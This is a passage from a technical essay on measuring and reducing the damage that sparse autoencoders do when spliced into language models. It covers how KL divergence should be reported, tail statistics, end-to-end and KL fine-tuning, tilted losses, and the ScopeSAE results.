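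Papers also differ in whether they average or sum KL over tokens. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL of 350 to 400 for two standard kinds of SAE in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and less than 150 for SAEs that keep only the k largest entries. These values are probably sums over a whole 512-token context, because no average over tokens could plausibly be that high. If so, dividing by 512 gives 0.7 to 0.8 nats per token for the first group and less than 0.3 for the second, which is in line with the 0.399 that *SharedSAE* reports for a closely related model. Papers could avoid this ambiguity by reporting KL in nats per token and stating the unit.

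### A minimal report

For each SAE, a paper could give readers everything they need in one table row, starting with the mean KL per token and a 95 per cent interval. The mean is worth keeping because it adds up correctly over a continuation. The interval should come from resampling whole texts, since treating neighbouring tokens as independent can make it far too narrow. The row would then give the median, which measures the damage at a typical token. A mean many times higher than the median shows that a minority of tokens causes most of the damage.

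The row should also include both the 99th and the 99.9th percentile. The 99th alone is not enough, as Q2_K_L shows, and the 99.9th alone would be unreliable in smaller samples. The tail mean over the worst 1 per cent also shows how large the divergence is on tokens beyond these percentiles and how much of the total divergence those tokens account for.

The row should also give the number of tokens and the number of texts, because the reliability of the other figures depends on them. With fewer than about 100,000 tokens, fewer than 100 values lie above the 99.9th percentile, so that percentile needs its own confidence interval. A caption can state that KL is measured from the original model to the spliced one, that it was computed from logits, and whether the first position of each text is included.

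Reporting the maximum is optional. The maximum can reveal a bug or an interesting failure if it is shown with the surrounding text, but it shouldn't be used to decide which of two SAEs is better.

A second row should give the same figures for a baseline of covariance-matched errors with the same length at each token. Without it, a 99.9th percentile of 5 nats could reflect either a poor SAE or a text with many fragile predictions. If the SAE's median matched the baseline's but its 99.9th percentile were three times as high, the SAE would be failing specifically at rare positions, which would be the ones to investigate.

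## Whether training on divergence removes the worst cases

Training an SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations usually lowers the average damage from splicing. It is unclear whether this also removes the worst cases, because the main results are averages. A related method gives extra weight to the worst examples during training, but when it was tried on SAEs, it was applied to the reconstruction loss rather than to KL.

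### What squared error overlooks

Braun and colleagues argue that a feature's effect on squared error may be a poor guide to its importance for the model's performance, because squared error ignores how the later layers respond. Suppose an SAE can represent only one of two features. Omitting feature A adds 4 units of squared error but changes the prediction by only 0.004 nats, because the later layers hardly use it. Omitting feature B adds 1 unit but changes the prediction by 0.5 nats. An SAE trained on squared error would keep A, while one trained on KL would keep B.

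Training on average KL should particularly help at the rare positions where KL is high. A position with a KL of 5 nats adds as much to the average as 500 positions with 0.01 nats each, even if its squared error is ordinary.

In practice, the extra weight is smaller than this suggests. Training adjusts the SAE according to the slope of the loss, and the slope of KL with respect to a token's logit is the spliced probability minus the original one, which can't exceed 1 in size. When an even split shifts to 57 to 43, the KL is 0.01 nats and the slope is 0.07. When a nearly certain token falls to a probability of 1 in 8,000, the KL is about 9 nats and the slope is about 1. The KL is about 900 times as high, but the slope is only about 14 times as steep. Removing 10 nats at one position also lowers the average by the same amount as removing 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 positions, so training may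 lower the average at ordinary positions if those are easier to improve.

### Training on the divergence itself

In end-to-end training, Braun and colleagues splice the SAE into the model and minimise the KL between the original and spliced predictions, together with a sparsity penalty. One variant also matches the activations at later layers. The end-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active directions per token as conventional ones to preserve the same performance. This fits Lee and Heimersheim's observation that these SAEs make long error vectors with low average KL, but neither finding shows whether the KL is also low at rare positions.

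End-to-end training is expensive because every step runs both the original and the spliced model and then passes gradients back through the spliced one. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that this quadruples the total computation. He proposes training on squared error as usual and switching to a mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL )

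Here α is the batch's squared error divided by its KL, so both terms always have the same size. Karvonen tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 500 million training tokens in total. Fine-tuning cut the loss increase from splicing by 20 to 50 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time for SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active directions. With 20 active directions, it did worse and hadn't fully converged.

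Karvonen reports only average losses, and the average can fall by the same amount with very different effects on the tail. In the earlier log-normal example, the worst 1 per cent of tokens account for 37 per cent of the total KL. The table shows three ways training could lower the mean by 37 per cent, a reduction within the range Karvonen reports.

| Change | Median (nats) | 99.9th percentile (nats) | Share held by worst 1% |
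|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 4.8 | 37% |
| KL falls by 37% at every token | 0.006 | 3.0 | 37% |
| KL falls to zero at the worst 1% only | 0.010 | 1.0 | 17% |
| KL falls by 59% at all tokens except the worst 1% | 0.004 | 4.8 | 59% |

In the last row, the mean improves as much as in the others while the worst tokens stay exactly as bad.

Karvonen's α, which divides the KL term by the batch's own KL, may also reduce the influence of the worst texts. If α is held constant when computing the gradient, as it must be to keep the KL from canceling out of the loss, this division has the same effect as training on the KL's logarithm. For equal squared errors, lowering a batch's average KL from 2 nats to 1 counts no more than lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01. Karvonen's batches in these comparisons contained only one or two sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a sequence full of bad tokens would have less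 influence per nat than an ordinary one. Within a batch, bad tokens still outweigh good ones. Braun and colleagues used a fixed α, which avoids this effect.

### An error that several methods can fix

Karvonen also tried adapters, which are small trainable corrections to a network whose other weights stay fixed. He put them in several places:

| What the adapter corrects | Reduction in loss, compared with fine-tuning the SAE |
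|---|---|
| All layers of the language model | Slightly smaller |
| Only the layers after the SAE | Much smaller |
| The SAE's output | About 60% as large |
| The SAE's own weights, with a correction of rank 2 | More than half as large |

The method from Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) leaves the SAE unchanged and adapts the language model around it, which is a drawback if the goal is to explain the original model.

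The gains from fine-tuning an SAE and from putting an adapter on its output largely overlap. When Karvonen added an adapter to an SAE he had already fine-tuned, the loss hardly improved further. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

Given the rank-2 result, more than half of the gain probably comes from a systematic error that many tokens share. A rank-2 change to the decoder can move reconstructions only within one fixed plane, and a rank-2 change to the encoder can respond to only two measurements of the activation. If the worst positions each lacked a different rare concept, such a small correction could hardly repair them all. But some of the worst positions could share an error too. First tokens and other tokens whose activations have very large norms have a dominant direction in common, and a correction along that direction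 might repair them together. Measuring KL separately at these tokens before and after fine-tuning would show whether it does.

Lower divergence also doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. On SAEBench's tests of how well dictionary directions match known concepts, fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others. Full end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than the others on several tests, despite a similar loss. Karvonen suggests these SAEs may have learned fundamentally different features.

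Different activations can lead to the same prediction, which is one reason to keep squared error in the loss. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone, the final loss was almost the same as with the mixture of KL and squared error, but the squared error was much higher. An SAE trained on KL alone could lower the KL at a bad position by reaching the right prediction through different activations, without recovering the feature it had lost. There would be fewer extreme KL values, but an explanation of that prediction might still be wrong.

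### Giving the worst examples more weight

Tilted empirical risk minimisation replaces the average loss with

(1/t) · ln( (1/N) Σ e^(t·L_i) )

where L_i is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As t grows, the largest loss dominates the sum, and the value approaches the maximum. During training, each example has a weight proportional to e^(t·L_i).

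The next table applies the formula to 100 tokens from each of two hypothetical SAEs, A and B. SAE A has a KL of 0.10 nats at every token, while SAE B has 0.01 nats at 99 tokens and 9.01 nats at the remaining one.

| Tilt t | Tilted loss, SAE A | Tilted loss, SAE B | Weight of SAE B's bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 8.5 | Almost 100% |
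| Towards infinity | 0.10 | 9.01 | 100% |

Even a modest tilt separates two SAEs with the same mean. But as t rises from 0.1 to 1, the bad token's influence grows from slight to nearly total. Heavy tails make this worse, because the average of e^(t·L) is infinite for any heavy-tailed distribution. A tilted KL would stay finite, since KL has a ceiling, but a handful of tokens could determine it. Training on the tail mean might be more stable, because it weights all of the worst 1 per cent of tokens equally.

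In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used tilting to help SAEs represent rare concepts. They took a small sample of text on one subject, retrieved similar passages from a large corpus and fine-tuned a general SAE on them to produce what they call a Specialized SAE. For physics, they expanded about 9,200 tokens into 13.9 million. Fine-tuning on the average loss still favours concepts that are common within the subject, so they also tried a tilt of 500 and a tilt of one billion, which makes the objective practically the maximum loss.

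Their clearest evidence about extreme errors comes from a separate test on a million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with only 64 dictionary directions and a tilt of one billion had a lower maximum reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE, but a slightly higher average error. Its errors on low-frequency tokens were also smaller and less variable. In the physics SAEs for a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters, tilting increased the share of low-frequency tokens that at least one dictionary direction strongly promoted. The tilted SAEs had similar average loss after splicing to untilted SAEs when L0 was between about 85 and 100, but higher loss outside that range.

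This shows that a training objective can lower the worst reconstruction error while making the average only slightly worse. Muhamed and colleagues tilted the SAE's own loss, the squared error plus the sparsity penalty, so their result doesn't show that the worst KL also falls. The largest squared error may occur where it has little effect on the prediction. In models whose activations have very large norms at a few tokens, those tokens could receive nearly all the weight and leave little for rare concepts. Tilting the KL would avoid this mismatch, but it would require as much computation as end-to-end training.

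Choosing the training data may help with rare concepts as much as changing the loss. Muhamed and colleagues used an untilted Specialized SAE to find and remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 88.5 per cent with this SAE, compared with 76.0 per cent with a general one. Li and colleagues cut the KL at one chat model's turn markers by a factor of more than 100 by training the SAE on properly formatted conversations. This reduction is better evidence of less damage at the worst tokens than any of the KL-training results, and it came mainly from new data and formatting.

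### Higher divergence with a lower loss

KL training is based on the assumption that lower divergence is better, which Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute in *ScopeSAE*. Their SAE lowers the average next-token loss below the original model's but raises the KL. For each token, it uses gradients to pick the layer whose activation most influences the prediction, and replaces only that layer's activation. The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 64 active directions. The reported KL values are probably sums over 512-token texts, so the last column shows them divided by 512.

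| SAE | Change in loss (nats) | Reported KL | Probable KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.97 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 | 0.19 |
| Standard SAE keeping the k largest entries | +0.10 | 109 | 0.21 |

Zeng and colleagues explain that the SAE sharpens the prediction by discarding parts of the activation that don't support it. Adding back the part of the error perpendicular to the prediction's gradient raised the loss by 0.33 nats. When they fine-tuned the decoder on KL, the spliced model moved back towards the original and the improvement disappeared.

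The method initially used the true next token to pick the layer, so this choice could have leaked the answer. Zeng and colleagues ruled this out by using the original model's top prediction instead, which lowered the loss by about the same amount. With the true token, the loss fell by 0.44 nats where the original's top prediction was correct and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. The spliced model therefore seems to be more confident in the original's predictions, whether or not they are right.

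Sharpening may not account for all of the KL. Suppose the original gives its top token a probability of 0.60, the spliced model gives it 0.93, and the other tokens shrink in proportion. If the top token is correct, the loss falls by 0.44 nats, but the KL is only 0.43, less than half of the 0.97 average. This comparison is rough because the real average covers many different predictions. The rest of the KL could come from stronger sharpening at some tokens or from a few ruined predictions, and Zeng and colleagues publish no tail statistics to distinguish these. Two older SAE designs in the same comparison had even higher KL, around 650, without any improvement in loss, so high KL alone doesn't indicate sharpening. Counting how often the top token changes at the worst positions would help separate sharpened predictions from ruined ones.

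The result also needs independent replication because this is a surprisingly large gain from compressing a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loss fell by 1.15 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token more than tripled.

Even if the gain is real, a better predictor isn't necessarily a better description of the original model. A researcher studying how the model reaches its correct answers may prefer to remove activity that only makes them less likely. But that activity affects what the original model does, including its uncertainty and mistakes. In the example above, the original assigns 40 per cent probability to tokens other than its top one, and the spliced model assigns 7 per cent. Someone using the SAE to study how often the model produces an unlikely but harmful continuation would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost six.
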